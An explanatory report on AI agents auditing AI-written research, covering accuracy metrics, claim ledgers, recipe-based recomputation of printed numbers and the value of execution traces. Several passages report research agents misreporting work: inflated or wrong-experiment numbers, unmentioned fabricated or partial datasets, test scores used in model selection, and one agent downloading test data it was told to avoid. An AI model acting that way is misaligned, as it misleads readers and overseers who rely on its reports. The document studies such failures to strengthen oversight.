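# How well AI agents audit AI-produced work, and which questions still need people

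## What an audit is and how its accuracy is measured

An audit checks finished or ongoing work against the evidence it rests on and produces findings that others can verify. Financial auditors trace the figures in a company's accounts back to invoices and bank statements. Research auditors similarly trace each claim in a scientific paper back to the code, data and experiments behind it. The same approach applies to software and mathematical proofs. An AI auditor is a language model or, more often, an agent, which is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a file system, a code interpreter or web search.

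Agents also produce a growing share of the work that needs auditing. They write whole papers, codebases and proofs faster than the people responsible can read them, so people have begun asking other agents to check the work. Whether that helps depends on how many real errors the checking agents catch and how much sound work they flag as wrong.

### Audit, peer review and automated tests

In peer review, experts read a manuscript and give an opinion on it, usually to advise a journal or conference on whether to accept it. They seldom run the code. An AI reviewer, meaning a model that reads a paper and writes comments, a score or a recommendation, mostly works the same way. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of reviewing mainly assesses the quality of the text. Such reviewing cannot reliably catch, for example, a score that an agent typed into the script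 instead of computing it.

In an automated test, by contrast, a programmer specifies an input and the expected output, and the computer checks whether the software returns that output. The result is definite, but it covers only what the programmer thought to test. A program can pass every test even though the paper describes a different method.

Suppose a paper says that a new module raised a model's accuracy from 71% to 74%. A reviewer might ask whether three points are interesting, and a test might confirm that the module runs without crashing. An auditor checks that the module is in the code, that the program called it during the experiment, that a run produced the 74%, and that the 71% run differed only in lacking the module. Any of these checks can fail while the others pass. Shen and colleagues' list of faults to look for in agent-written research includes modules that exist in the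 code but never run. They also point out that rerunning an experiment can reproduce the reported number even when the method differs from the one in the paper.

### Why checking has fallen behind

The clearest figures on volume come from arXiv, the largest server for preprints, which are papers posted without waiting for peer review. Volunteer moderators screen the submissions. According to arXiv's own announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), submissions roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and roughly doubled again in the next two, to 40,363 in September 2026.

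On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers a month and three active at once. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap. arXiv allows authors to use AI tools if they disclose it, so the number of papers doesn't by itself measure bad work, but arXiv complained of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of dense, AI-written ones. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors were taking up a disproportionate part of the moderators' time, which could leave other people's papers waiting for days or weeks (Gault, 2026). Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, the first month of the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

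The same shift is happening in software. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, people propose changes to code through "pull requests", which a colleague normally reviews before accepting. The share of pull requests that began with an agent's draft rose from 17% in March 2026 to more than 40% in September, according to GitHub figures reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

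In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of off-the-shelf coding agents a statement of scope and access to the literature and computing tools, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced notes, formal proofs and paper-length drafts in five areas of physical science and optimization theory. The researchers estimate that reviewing it all would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, which makes the rest harder to dismiss without review.

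Gusev and Bernal Neira also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and United Kingdom. Of the respondents whose work AI speeds up, 46% use over a quarter of the saved hours to check what it produced. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that every publication system assumes authors have checked their own work before reviewers check it again. When one person can produce more than they can read, that first check is missing, and adding reviewers will not restore it.

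### What an auditor can see

An auditor may have up to four things to examine: the report that makes the claims, the code, the data, and the trace. The trace is the record of how the work was made, including logs, intermediate results, code versions and discarded runs. With the report alone, an auditor can check little more than whether its numbers agree with one another. The code shows whether the described method exists, and the data let the auditor rerun it. An auditor usually needs the trace to find out that someone ran forty experiments and reported only the best one.

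Traces are also the records auditors most often lack. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public record of 24 automated research systems. Code had been released for 20 of the systems (83%), but execution traces or seeds for only nine (38%). Seeds are the starting values for a program's random numbers, and anyone repeating a run exactly would need them. The sample is small, and the researchers did not test whether the released code still runs, so the share of systems with usable code may be lower.

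An audit needs a third verdict besides "right" and "wrong" for claims that the available records can't settle. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sort claims into supported, drifted (the evidence contradicts the claim or does not match it) and unverifiable. Their headline measure is the combined share of drifted and unverifiable claims, which can look alarming. For one system, AI-Scientist-v2, on a traffic-forecasting task, it was 100% for claims that the tested code matched the described method. Of those nine claims, one was a confirmed mismatch and eight were unverifiable. Wang and colleagues had a stake in the result because they were comparing AI-Scientist-v2 with their own system, but they report the two counts separately.

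Before starting their audit, Shen and colleagues set aside 92 of 188 agent-made repositories (collections of code and results, each with a report) as unverifiable, 79 of them because a dataset or a trained model was unavailable. Any error rate they report therefore describes only the remaining 96 repositories and may not hold for the ones they excluded.

### Mechanical and judgement questions

Some audit questions are mechanical, meaning a fixed procedure answers them and anyone who runs it gets the same result. Others are judgement questions, whose answers depend on weighing evidence or choosing a standard.

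One result can raise both mechanical and judgement questions. On the traffic task, the system that Wang and colleagues built reduced its average forecasting error from 1.588 to 1.556 on a dataset called PEMS-BAY. Checking those two averages against the logged results is mechanical, because anyone with the logs can recompute them. But two competent auditors might disagree about whether a 2% improvement on one dataset shows that the design forecasts traffic better in general, which is a judgement question. Wang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the conditions they tested. A broader conclusion would risk overreach, meaning a claim wider or stronger than the evidence supports.

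Mechanical checks are older than AI-written papers. The program statcheck recalculates each p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect) from the test statistic printed beside it and flags any mismatch. For *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) ran it on more than 250,000 published results. GRIM, a test that Nick Brown and James Heathers devised, checks whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. For example, twenty whole-number answers cannot average 3.47, because their mean must be a multiple of 0.05.

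A mechanical check can still make mistakes. Researchers who run many tests sometimes raise their p-values to correct for the number of tests, and statcheck doesn't account for this. It therefore flags some correct values as errors, and it flags the same ones on every run.

Ding and colleagues rank checks in eight levels. Proof assistants, programs that verify every step of a formal proof, are at the top, followed by executable tests. Human experts come sixth, and a model's own judgment comes last. The order reflects how far a pass guarantees that the claim is true, and how hard it is to pass without being right. They stress that the ranking applies to checks, not systems, because a single paper usually contains claims at several levels. For example, a computer can confirm that a fitted equation predicts measurements that weren't used to fit it, but this doesn't establish that the equation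 is the true physical law, because many equations can fit the same data. Ding and colleagues warn that readers tend to find the second claim more credible because the first was confirmed.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Measuring an auditor takes a set of items whose true condition somebody already knows. Experts can label them, or the tester can insert planted errors, known mistakes put in on purpose to see whether the auditor finds them. Take 100 claims, of which 10 are flawed, and an imaginary auditor that flags 17:

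| | Flawed claims | Sound claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor flags | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Auditor passes | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The *base rate* is the share of claims that are flawed before any audit (here 10 of 100, or 10%). The *detection rate*, also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of real errors that the auditor flags (8 of 10, or 80%). The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound claims that the auditor flags (9 of 90, or 10%). *Precision* is the share of flags that point to a real error (8 of 17, or 47%).

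Those last two figures are easy to confuse. This auditor wrongly flags only one sound claim in ten, yet more than half of the claims it flags for investigation are sound, because sound claims outnumber flawed ones nine to one. Precision would be even lower if flaws were rarer.

Accuracy is the share of all claims that the auditor gets right, which is 89% here (8 flagged correctly plus 81 passed correctly). An auditor could score higher without catching a single flawed claim. If it passed everything without reading it, it would be right about all 90 sound claims and score 90%.

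Researchers who want one number often use F1 instead. It is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

The auditor in the table has an F1 of 0.59. F1 is the harmonic mean of detection and precision, so it stays low when either is low. Flagging all 100 claims would raise detection to 100% but reduce precision to 10%. The ordinary average of those is 0.55, but F1 is only 0.18. An auditor that passes every claim gets an F1 of zero.

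F1 counts a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad, though the people relying on an audit would rarely see them that way. It also depends on the base rate of errors. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a paper on an AI research system of that name, describes an experiment in which researchers took 50 claims the system had made and altered 25 of them to inflate the results. An AI auditor with access to the system's trace then scored an F1 of 0.965, or roughly two wrong calls in fifty. That is a strong result, but flagging every claim would have scored 0.67 because half were corrupted. The same strategy would score only 0.18 in the table above, so an F1 score is hard to interpret without its base rate.

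Measured accuracy also depends on the unit counted. *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses* notes that when researchers ran statcheck on psychology articles from 1985 to 2013, 12.9% of the articles contained at least one gross inconsistency, an error large enough to change the statistical conclusion. Only 1.4% of the individual p-values were grossly inconsistent. A checker that passed everything would therefore be correct for 87.1% of the articles, or 98.6% of the p-values.

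A detection rate should count errors the auditor never reached as misses. Nuijten and colleagues compared the program statcheck with an earlier hand search of 49 articles and found that it had read 67.5% of the results, mostly missing those in tables or in an unusual format. If errors were spread evenly, even a flawless check of the results it read would find only about two thirds of the errors.

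## Splitting the work into questions and giving the auditor evidence

An auditor first has to decide what to check, because even a short paper makes more claims than anyone can examine with equal care. *ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes an eight-page computer-vision paper containing 926 numbers that come from the experiments' result files, and that count excludes the sentences interpreting them. After choosing the claims, the auditor needs the records that could show them to be false.

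### Listing the claims

Udell (2026), in *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, advises auditors to start from a paper's consequential claims rather than its code. The auditor reads the abstract, conclusions and named contributions to identify these claims, then finds the evidence for each, such as a proof, citation, table or computation. Checks whose results could change the conclusion come first.

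The order matters because agents produce so many findings. Udell's group had agents audit 50 papers from two optimization journals, and they returned 1,105 candidate findings, or about 22 per paper. Experts have not yet judged them, so nobody knows how many are real errors. The candidates range from swapped labels on a figure to a theorem whose conclusion becomes 0 ≥ 2 on an example with three variables. If an auditor lists findings like these without ranking them, the reader has to work out which ones matter most.

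A sentence that combines mechanical and judgement questions becomes several entries on the list. In another of Udell's candidate findings, a paper reported that its method ran 2.5 times faster, but its released timing data show a factor of 1.32. Anyone with those data can recompute the ratio, but whether the comparison was fair is a separate question.

Nguyen and Bagci's ScientistCrew is a system of 30 agents that writes a paper from a folder of finished experiments, and one agent keeps a list of this kind. Each entry in the "claim ledger" holds a claim, its scope, its evidence and a rating of its strength. The evidence for a number is a "recipe", a few lines of Python that read the raw results and return the value. In a small study of mislabeled training data, for example, one claim was that removing suspect examples and refitting the model recovered most of a gap in average accuracy. The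 entry limited this claim to a single dataset of handwritten digits. The study had a second dataset, and without the stated scope a writer could have claimed the result for both.

The ledger also lists what the study did not test. If the researchers ran only logistic regression, one kind of linear classifier, the ledger lists "linear classifiers" as a phrase that would claim too much. Nguyen and Bagci added this feature after people found overbroad sentences that the system's own claim auditor had passed. The feature works only for phrases that somebody thought to list.

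A claim missing from the ledger is likely to go unchecked. An agent that writes both the paper and the ledger can easily overlook the same thing in both, so it seems safer for the auditor to list the claims in the finished text and compare that list with the author's ledger.

The list also changes during the audit. In Udell's scheme, each result determines the next check. When an equation looks suspicious, the agent works through a small example by hand. If the example seems to refute a theorem, the agent checks whether the example satisfies the theorem's assumptions and discards the counterexample if it doesn't. If the test itself is faulty, the agent fixes it and runs it again.

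### Code, agents and people

ScientistCrew follows the rule "decide in code whatever code can decide". Code can decide, for example, whether a quotation occurs in the source or whether a p-value is below 0.05, and an agent can't change the result by arguing.

No simple program can establish whether a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it, so Nguyen and Bagci give that question to an agent. They still use code to check the form of the answer. When the agent reports a problem in a paper, for instance, it must quote the offending sentence, and a program confirms that the sentence is in the paper. An accurate quotation can be irrelevant, so it doesn't prove the agent right, but it lets a person check the finding by reading two short passages instead of two papers.

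Udell argues that machines should "gather auditable evidence" while people "exercise scientific judgment". Machines would run checks, expose discrepancies, and state what remains uncertain or unresolved. People would decide how serious an error is, what standard of evidence applies, whether the work is new in its context, whether it matters, and whether to publish it.

Most topics need work from both an agent and a person. For a theorem, an agent can test proof steps and search for counterexamples, while a mathematician considers what the theorem means and how much any remaining gap matters. For an experiment, the agent reruns the code and a person judges whether the design was adequate. For a claim that a result is new, the agent can provide earlier papers with quoted passages, and a person decides whether any of them amounts to the same result. Udell would let the machine organize the context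 for judging significance, but not assign a score.

Udell recommends this division but does not report an experiment testing it. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites some evidence in its favor. In one comparison, off-the-shelf language models concentrated on technical validity and paid less attention to novelty than human experts did. In a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, human evaluators were more likely to select the proposals that people had rated as more novel, but GPT-4o was not. GPT-4o is far behind current models, so the gap may have narrowed.

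The table below applies Nguyen and Bagci's rule and Udell's division to ten common questions.

| Question | Settled by | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the printed number recompute? | Code | Raw results and the calculation that produced the number |
| Does the reference exist? | Code | A record in a bibliographic database |
| Does the cited paper support the sentence? | Agent, quoting both texts | The full text of the cited paper |
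| Does the code match the described method? | Agent, quoting the paper and the code | The method section, the code version used, and a log showing that it ran |
| Did test data influence training or the choice of model? | Agent, quoting code and logs | The code that splits the data, and a log of every evaluation |
| Did the authors leave out failed runs? | Agent, or code if the list of runs is complete | Every run, including discarded ones |
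| Does the claim outrun the data? | Agent, quoting the claim and the results; people for close cases | The claim's scope, all the results, and a list of what the study did not test |
| Is the baseline (the method used for comparison) fair? | People, with evidence from an agent | Settings, tuning effort and computing budget for both methods |
| Is it new? | People, with evidence from an agent | Earlier papers, and an account of where the agent searched |
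| Does it matter? | People | Knowledge of the field and of who would use the result |

Several of these placements depend on the case. Udell's agents reported that one paper's released files were missing all 48 runs of a comparison method. Code can detect this gap if it has a list of the expected runs. Without one, an agent has to infer that runs are missing from hints such as skipped run numbers.

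An agent can also settle part of the question of whether a baseline is fair. When Udell's group audited its own work, it found that its code counted gradient calls, a standard measure of computing effort in optimization, differently for the methods it compared. An agent can quote the two counting rules, but someone who knows the methods needs to judge whether the difference is large enough to undermine the comparison.

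### What makes a question mechanical

A question is mechanical only if the auditor has a standard set in advance, access to the source, and a record that the author cannot alter. If any of these is missing, even a question that looks like simple arithmetic may have no definite answer.

Whether 1.556 "matches" 1.56 depends on the standard, in this case a rounding rule, and an auditor who picks the rule after seeing the mismatch can reach either verdict. A well-chosen standard can also make a vaguer question checkable by code. One of Udell's candidate findings concerns a claim that a method "consistently outperforms" others, although the paper's own tables show losses. In ScientistCrew, a ledger claim containing "every", "all" or "consistently" needs one recipe to count the settings where the claim holds and another to count the settings it covers. The system can rate the claim as strong only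 if the two numbers are equal.

A check with a fixed standard can still use the wrong standard. ScientistCrew at first checked references for tampering by comparing their text with the versions fetched from a database. In one run, an agent corrected dashes, an accent and similar details in nine references, and the program flagged all nine. Nguyen and Bagci changed the check to compare the title, authors, year and other content instead. Another of their checks misclassified a sentence reporting that a result was *not* significant as a claim of significance.

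An auditor needs access to the part of a source that bears on the claim. ScientistCrew's citation auditor reads only the abstracts of cited papers, so it has to return "unverifiable" when a sentence relies on something in the body of a paper, even though anyone with the full text could check it.

The last condition is a record outside the author's control. An agent that can edit both a paper and the results behind it can make them agree without making either correct. This might happen without bad intent, for example if an agent deletes failed runs as clutter while tidying its working folder. ScientistCrew reduces the problem by fetching references from databases instead of letting agents type them, and by rejecting any recipe that contains the answer instead of calculating it.

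*DiscoveryAgent*'s developers store its code in Git, which records successive versions of files. Each saved change has a label for the research stage that produced it. But anyone with full control of a Git repository can rewrite its history, so a copy held by someone else gives stronger protection.

The auditor shouldn't be able to change the record either. DiscoveryAgent's standard audit agent can read and search files but has no tools for writing or editing them. A second version can rerun analyses, but it can only read the original files and saves its own work in a separate folder, so a later reader can tell which results came from the research and which from the audit.

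### What the finished paper hides

The auditor now needs the records themselves. *The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) measured how much difference they make. It studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research and write it up. The researchers invented a task so that it would not be in the underlying models' training data. Each item was a row of colored shapes, and a hidden rule determined whether to accept or reject it. For example, the rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

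Using this task, Luo and colleagues tested for four methodological pitfalls.

**Choosing convenient benchmarks.** The researchers offered each system 20 benchmarks (standard test sets for comparing methods) of varying difficulty and asked it to choose four. More than 80% of Agent Laboratory's selections were the first four on the list, whatever their difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across difficulty levels until the researchers showed it the best known score for each benchmark, after which it favored the easier ones. A reader of the finished paper would have no reason to suspect how the system chose its benchmarks.

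**Letting test data leak into training.** Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that a method without access to those labels should reach at most about 80% or 70% accuracy. They found no clear sign that either system had let test data leak into training. Some scores exceeded the limit because the systems had used only part of the data or generated their own, without mentioning it in the paper. The researchers treated this as a fifth category, dataset fabrication.

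To test for metric misuse, the researchers gave Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 two equally valid metrics and arranged the test data so that the two would disagree. They wanted to see whether either system would report only the flattering one. Neither did so systematically. When one of the metrics came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported only that one, even when the other gave a better score. The AI Scientist v2 often ignored both and used something else.

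Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 both run several experiments and use a language model to select the best. The selector should ignore test scores, because choosing by them makes the final result look better than it is. Luo and colleagues gave each selector five candidates, then reversed the candidates' test scores while leaving the training and validation scores unchanged. Agent Laboratory's selector picked the candidate with the best training and validation scores 78.5% of the time before the reversal and 43.5% after it. The AI Scientist v2's selector chose the candidate with the worst training and validation scores nearly half the time. This happened because both systems were designed to include test scores in the selector's input.

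Only the logs reveal this last pitfall, because they include the four candidates that the paper leaves out.

Luo and colleagues then built an AI auditor and tested it on equal numbers of flawed and clean projects, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The auditor classified 53.7% of projects correctly when given only the paper, and 81.5% when also given the logs and code. Its F1 score rose from 0.42 to 0.81.

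If those figures pool all the projects, we can use them to roughly estimate the detection and false-alarm rates. With only the paper, the auditor would have caught about a third of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the clean ones. With the logs and code, it would have caught nearly four fifths and wrongly flagged about a sixth.

Half the projects in this test were flawed, which is a high base rate. If only one in ten were flawed, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 13% from the paper alone, hardly better than picking projects at random. Full access would raise precision to about 35%, a large improvement, but roughly two of every three flagged projects would still be sound, so someone would have to examine each flag before acting on it.

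The test was also easier than an ordinary audit in that the auditor's instructions included rules for detecting each pitfall. Luo and colleagues call this a "rule-guided forensic prompting framework" and warn against treating it as a general auditor. They also created some of the flawed projects by altering clean ones, including all the examples of data leakage and metric misuse. The comparison between the two conditions is more informative than the 81.5%, because the auditor had the same detection rules in both.

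### When the evidence is there but hard to find

An auditor can have the whole trace and still miss an error in it. DiscoveryAgent's developers examined this by auditing their own system, Kosmos (another AI research system), and a general-purpose coding agent running in a loop. Each system had built a program to classify variable stars, which are stars whose brightness changes.

For each system, Claude models corrupted 25 of 50 claims, as described earlier, and repeated this with five different selections. The eight kinds of corruption included changing a result or a sample size, removing a stated limitation, and describing a validation step that never took place. GPT-5.6 models did the auditing, so that no model family audited its own corruptions. The auditor had no network access.

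The strongest auditor scored an F1 of 0.965 on DiscoveryAgent's own claims when it had the full trace, but 0.268 when it had only the report. It also did badly without the traces on the other two systems, scoring 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent.

These report-only scores are lower than the 0.67 that an auditor would earn by flagging every claim. The scoring rule may explain part of the gap. The auditor could label a claim supported, misrepresented or uncertain, but only "misrepresented" counted as catching a corrupted claim. Answering "uncertain" about a corrupted claim therefore counted as a miss, even though it is the right answer when the auditor has no evidence to consult. The low scores show that the report didn't contain the information needed to find the errors, not that the auditor reasoned badly.

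With access to the traces, the same auditor did less well on Kosmos and the coding agent than on DiscoveryAgent. The developers looked at the corruptions it missed:

- The Kosmos report had inflated the share of stars with data in one color band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits caught it. The summary that an auditor would naturally open did not contain the true figure and only pointed to another file that did.
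- The rate at which the Kosmos program confused two rare types of star had fallen from 43% to 34% in the report. Five of nine audits caught this. The correct value was in the output of a notebook (a file mixing code and results), not in the main results table.
- The coding agent's report had lost a warning that the same data had served both to choose the model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed the omission, because the evidence was spread over separate experiments that nothing linked together.
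- In the coding agent's trace, several summaries mixed scores from different versions of the model. Seven of nine audits recovered the true scores for rare types of star.

DiscoveryAgent's trace has a more regular layout. The system divides research into rounds, one for each hypothesis, and each round into single requests to a specialized agent. Every request produces a file recording the state of the work and a readable summary of the result. The coding agent left one large folder of logs, code and figures accumulated over the project. The layout seems to matter more for weaker auditors. Two less capable versions of GPT-5.6 came close to the strongest one on DiscoveryAgent's trace but fell further behind on the other two traces.

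The developers of one of the three systems ran this comparison, and the traces differed in content as well as layout. The corruptions might also have been easier to spot in one report than in another. To adjust for this, the developers had language models rate the difficulty of each corruption without knowing which system it came from, and DiscoveryAgent kept its advantage after the adjustment. They did not test different layouts of the same trace, which would have isolated the effect of layout. Still, the missed errors make a persuasive case that including the evidence is not always enough, because each time it was present and an auditor failed to connect it to the claim.

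A more important limit is that the experimenters corrupted the reports but not the traces. The auditor had to find claims that disagreed with the traces, and the developers state that the scores do not measure scientific correctness. A report can match its trace even when the research is wrong. In a later genetics project, DiscoveryAgent needed to identify paralogs, genes that arose by duplication of the same ancestral gene. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so all genes starting with "CD" counted as relatives. Genes that share first letters aren't necessarily related, and the mistake compromised that round's conclusion. A later audit revealed the method, but recognizing it as a mistake takes some knowledge of biology.

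A good trace also makes errors easier to repair. While developing a predictor of how mutations affect proteins, DiscoveryAgent downloaded test data it had been told to avoid. An audit agent traced some stored predictions back to the download and identified the round when it happened. The developers restored the project to its state at the end of round five, blocked the source of the data, and resumed. Without saved versions, they would have had to discard the project or guess which later results the data had affected. The developers also report that people given an audit agent and the trace found more planted errors than people given only the paper and code.

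### Getting the records to the auditor

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with any paper an AI system has produced. They acknowledge that these records take up storage and that some come from proprietary systems. The DiscoveryAgent results suggest that each claim should also point to the place in the record that supports it. Otherwise, an auditor could have every file and still need to search through thousands of them.

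A reviewer who has the records may not be allowed to give them to an AI auditor. Udell surveyed the policies of optimization journals in August 2026. Several journals, including *Mathematical Programming*, prohibit reviewers from giving an AI system any confidential text, figures or supplementary material. Others, such as *Management Science*, allow only systems that do not keep the manuscript, share it or train on it. *Operations Research* lets reviewers use public AI tools on papers that are already public as preprints.

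Udell, whose current audits take about 40 minutes each, proposes starting with public preprints and with manuscripts whose authors have agreed to an audit. The authors could correct misunderstandings in the findings before anyone else read them. Alternatively, a journal could commission one audit for all its reviewers to share, under a contract that protects the manuscript. Authors can most easily audit their own work, since they already have the files and need nobody's permission, and Luo and colleagues suggest that they run such checks before submitting. An outside auditor would still need an independent copy of the trace to confirm that the authors' audit had covered every run.

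## Checking numbers and references

Numbers and references are among the easiest parts of a paper to audit. An auditor who has the raw results can recalculate a number, and a database search can usually confirm that a cited work exists. Checking whether the work supports the sentence that cites it takes longer, because somebody has to read the work.

### Recomputing a printed number

ScientistCrew's recipes, the short programs that recompute its numbers, come from another tool by the same developers. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, describe a check that runs while an agent is still writing the paper:

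1. When the writing session starts, the checker takes a snapshot of the repository by storing a hash of every file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes.
2. Whenever the agent adds or changes a number, it attaches a tag that doesn't show in print and writes a recipe with the same name. The recipe must return an unrounded value, and a one-line description states what it computes, such as "accuracy (%) of our model with 12 frames".
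3. The checker reruns the recipe, notes which files it opens, and compares the result with the printed number.

The number passes if three conditions hold:

|r − v| ≤ ½ × 10^(−d), and ∅ ≠ F ⊆ D, and the recipe contains no banned step

Here r is the recipe's result, v is the printed value and d is the number of decimal places printed. The first condition allows a difference of up to half a unit in the last printed digit. F is the set of files that the recipe opened and D is the set of acceptable data files, so the second condition requires the recipe to open at least one file and only acceptable ones.

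Nguyen and Bagci illustrate this with an accuracy printed as 84.8% when the recipe returns 81.8421. A number printed to one decimal place can differ from the recipe's result by at most 0.05, so this one fails with a difference of 2.9579. A printed 81.8 would pass with a difference of 0.0421, but 81.9 would narrowly fail.

That example is invented, but the developers also give one from a real session. A paper reported a gain of +0.80, and the recipe returned 0.749682. The difference exceeded the 0.005 allowed for a number with two decimals, so the checker reported a failure and the agent changed the number to +0.75.

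The other two conditions block shortcuts. The first is that the data file must be outside the paper's own folder and unchanged since the snapshot, so an agent can't save the number it wants in a new file and cite it. Prose notes don't count as data because they may be out of date. The second is that the recipe can't contain the printed value typed in by hand or call a rounding function.

When a number fails the check, the agent receives the recomputed value and an instruction to check first that the recipe computes what the sentence describes. If it does, the agent should correct the number and leave the recipe unchanged. The checker skips whole numbers below 10, most of which are counts and section numbers, so it would not flag a paper that reports nine datasets instead of eight.

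### Why searching for a matching value fails

Searching the result files for a printed number is a weak check, because a real repository contains so many values that almost any number will match something. Nguyen and Bagci tested this on ten repositories, each containing between 3,217 and 579,052 values. They shifted every decimal number in the papers, usually by 2.0, and searched for both the real and the shifted versions. They found plausible matches for 94.8% of the real numbers and 91.2% of the shifted ones.

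Even an exact match can be misleading. If an agent reports the baseline's accuracy of 71.2% as its own method's, the search finds that number in the results and passes it. This mistake seems to be common. Nguyen and Bagci cite *Beyond Fabrication* (Alfaqeeh and colleagues, 2026), which found that most of the unsupported numbers it labeled in agent-written papers were real values from the wrong experiment, metric or run.

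A search also flags correct numbers, because agents often calculate averages and differences that no result file contains. When Nguyen and Bagci ran an earlier, search-based version of their checker on realistic edits, more than 80% of the numbers it flagged were correct new calculations.

### How many wrong numbers recomputing finds

To measure the checker's accuracy, Nguyen and Bagci had agents revise papers from the ten repositories, mostly in response to an AI reviewer. The agents added or changed 1,192 numbers, and the researchers drew 300 at random. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the larger Claude Opus 5.5, separately audited all 300 from the raw data without seeing the recipes. Both models labeled 13 numbers wrong and 193 correct, and one labeled nine others correct while the other labeled them wrong. At least one model classified each of the remaining 85 as a setting,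 a convention or not a claim.

About 4% of the numbers were wrong, mostly in small and believable ways. One paper printed 15.1 where the data gave 15.04. Another reported a difference of 48 episodes out of 200 as 48 percentage points instead of 24.

Recomputing caught 12 of the 13 agreed errors (a 92% detection rate) and flagged 24 of the 193 correct numbers (a 12% false-alarm rate). Because errors were rare, its precision was only about a third. The search-based checker flagged nearly as many correct numbers (22) but caught only one error.

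In many of the false alarms, the number was correct but its recipe was faulty. Eight recipes computed the wrong quantity, and seven read a prose note instead of raw data. The agents had written these recipes after finishing the papers. During a live session, an agent would get a message about each failure and could often fix the recipe.

The researchers also recomputed 122 of the numbers by hand, including every one that the models had called wrong or disagreed about, and found 16 errors. The recipe check had caught 14 of these, including two that both models had judged correct. An Opus agent auditing the finished papers caught 12 when the researchers set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged no more numbers than the recipe check did. Together, the two methods caught all 16.

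Recomputing missed two errors. In one, the text reported 14 data series when there were 12, and the number passed because the recipe had counted two variants as separate series. The other was a percentage with the wrong denominator. The checker can establish that a calculation gives the printed value, but not that it is the calculation the sentence describes.

A recipe can mislead an auditor in the same way. In an earlier audit, Nguyen and Bagci let the model auditors read the recipes. When they repeated the audit without the recipes, 17 of the 40 errors from the first round received a different verdict. In about ten of those cases, the first auditor had followed a recipe that computed something slightly different from what the sentence described. An auditor should therefore work out what to calculate from the sentence before looking at the recipe.

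A pass also depends on the raw data. If test data leaked into training, the inflated score will recompute perfectly.

### When the check should run

Nguyen and Bagci also tested whether it matters when the check runs. They prepared 24 papers from eight repositories and planted 138 errors, usually six per paper. Four of the six made the paper's own method look 6 to 13% better, and the other two changed a last digit. Sonnet then revised each paper in response to an AI review. The researchers repeated this with the check in different places:

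| Arrangement | Planted errors left per paper | Agent's turns per paper |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 7.1 |
| Check offered as an optional tool | 2.96 | 6.6 |
| Edits refused at random, with no check | 2.71 | 16.5 |
| Opus audit after the session, then a second revision | 0.12 | 14.0, plus 18.6 for the auditor |
| Automatic check with a message after each edit | 0 | 8.7 |
| Automatic check that refuses failing edits | 0 | 19.9 |
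| Recipe fills in the number automatically | 0 | 7.8 |

Offering Sonnet the check as a tool made almost no difference. All three automatic versions removed every planted error, but refusing edits worked no better than sending a message and took more than twice as many turns. The random refusals, which served as a placebo, showed that retrying doesn't help much unless the agent learns which number is wrong.

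The automatic check also worked when the researchers told Sonnet not to weaken the paper's headline results. When Sonnet got a message after each edit, it still corrected all 96 errors that made the paper's method look better.

Other models did better than Sonnet when the tool was optional. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 left 0.83 errors per paper and Opus left none, but both took at least five times as many turns as Sonnet. Nguyen and Bagci didn't record whether these models called the tool or test them without a check, so the models may have revised more carefully rather than used the tool. The automatic check removed every planted error for both models.

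The zeros are less impressive than they look, because every planted error was in a number that already had a working recipe. Any check that ran was almost certain to detect the error, so the experiment mainly measured whether the check ran and whether the agent acted on the result. This is a good reason to run the check automatically, but it doesn't show that an automatic check would find every wrong number in an ordinary paper, where some of the recipes would be wrong too.

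The end-of-session audit came close to matching the automatic checks, but it led the agent to change 14 numbers that their recipes had confirmed. Thirteen of these came from a disagreement in one paper about which models to count. The audit also requires a second run of a large model, whereas rerunning the recipes needs no model. Rerunning them took about a second or less for six of the eight repositories and about 80 seconds for the slowest.

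An automatic check can also stop working without anyone noticing. In early runs, the checker did nothing if it ran out of time, looked for the paper in the wrong folder after the agent changed folders, and missed edits the agent made through the command line. In each case, the lack of a warning looked like a pass. The developers fixed these faults and recommend keeping a log of every check.

### Does the cited work exist?

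Language models sometimes invent references with plausible titles and authors. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers to estimate how many invented ones reach the literature. They searched for each title in two large databases, then searched Google Scholar for the titles they hadn't found. Some real references never match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers used the rate of unmatched references from before language models became common as a baseline and counted only the excess.

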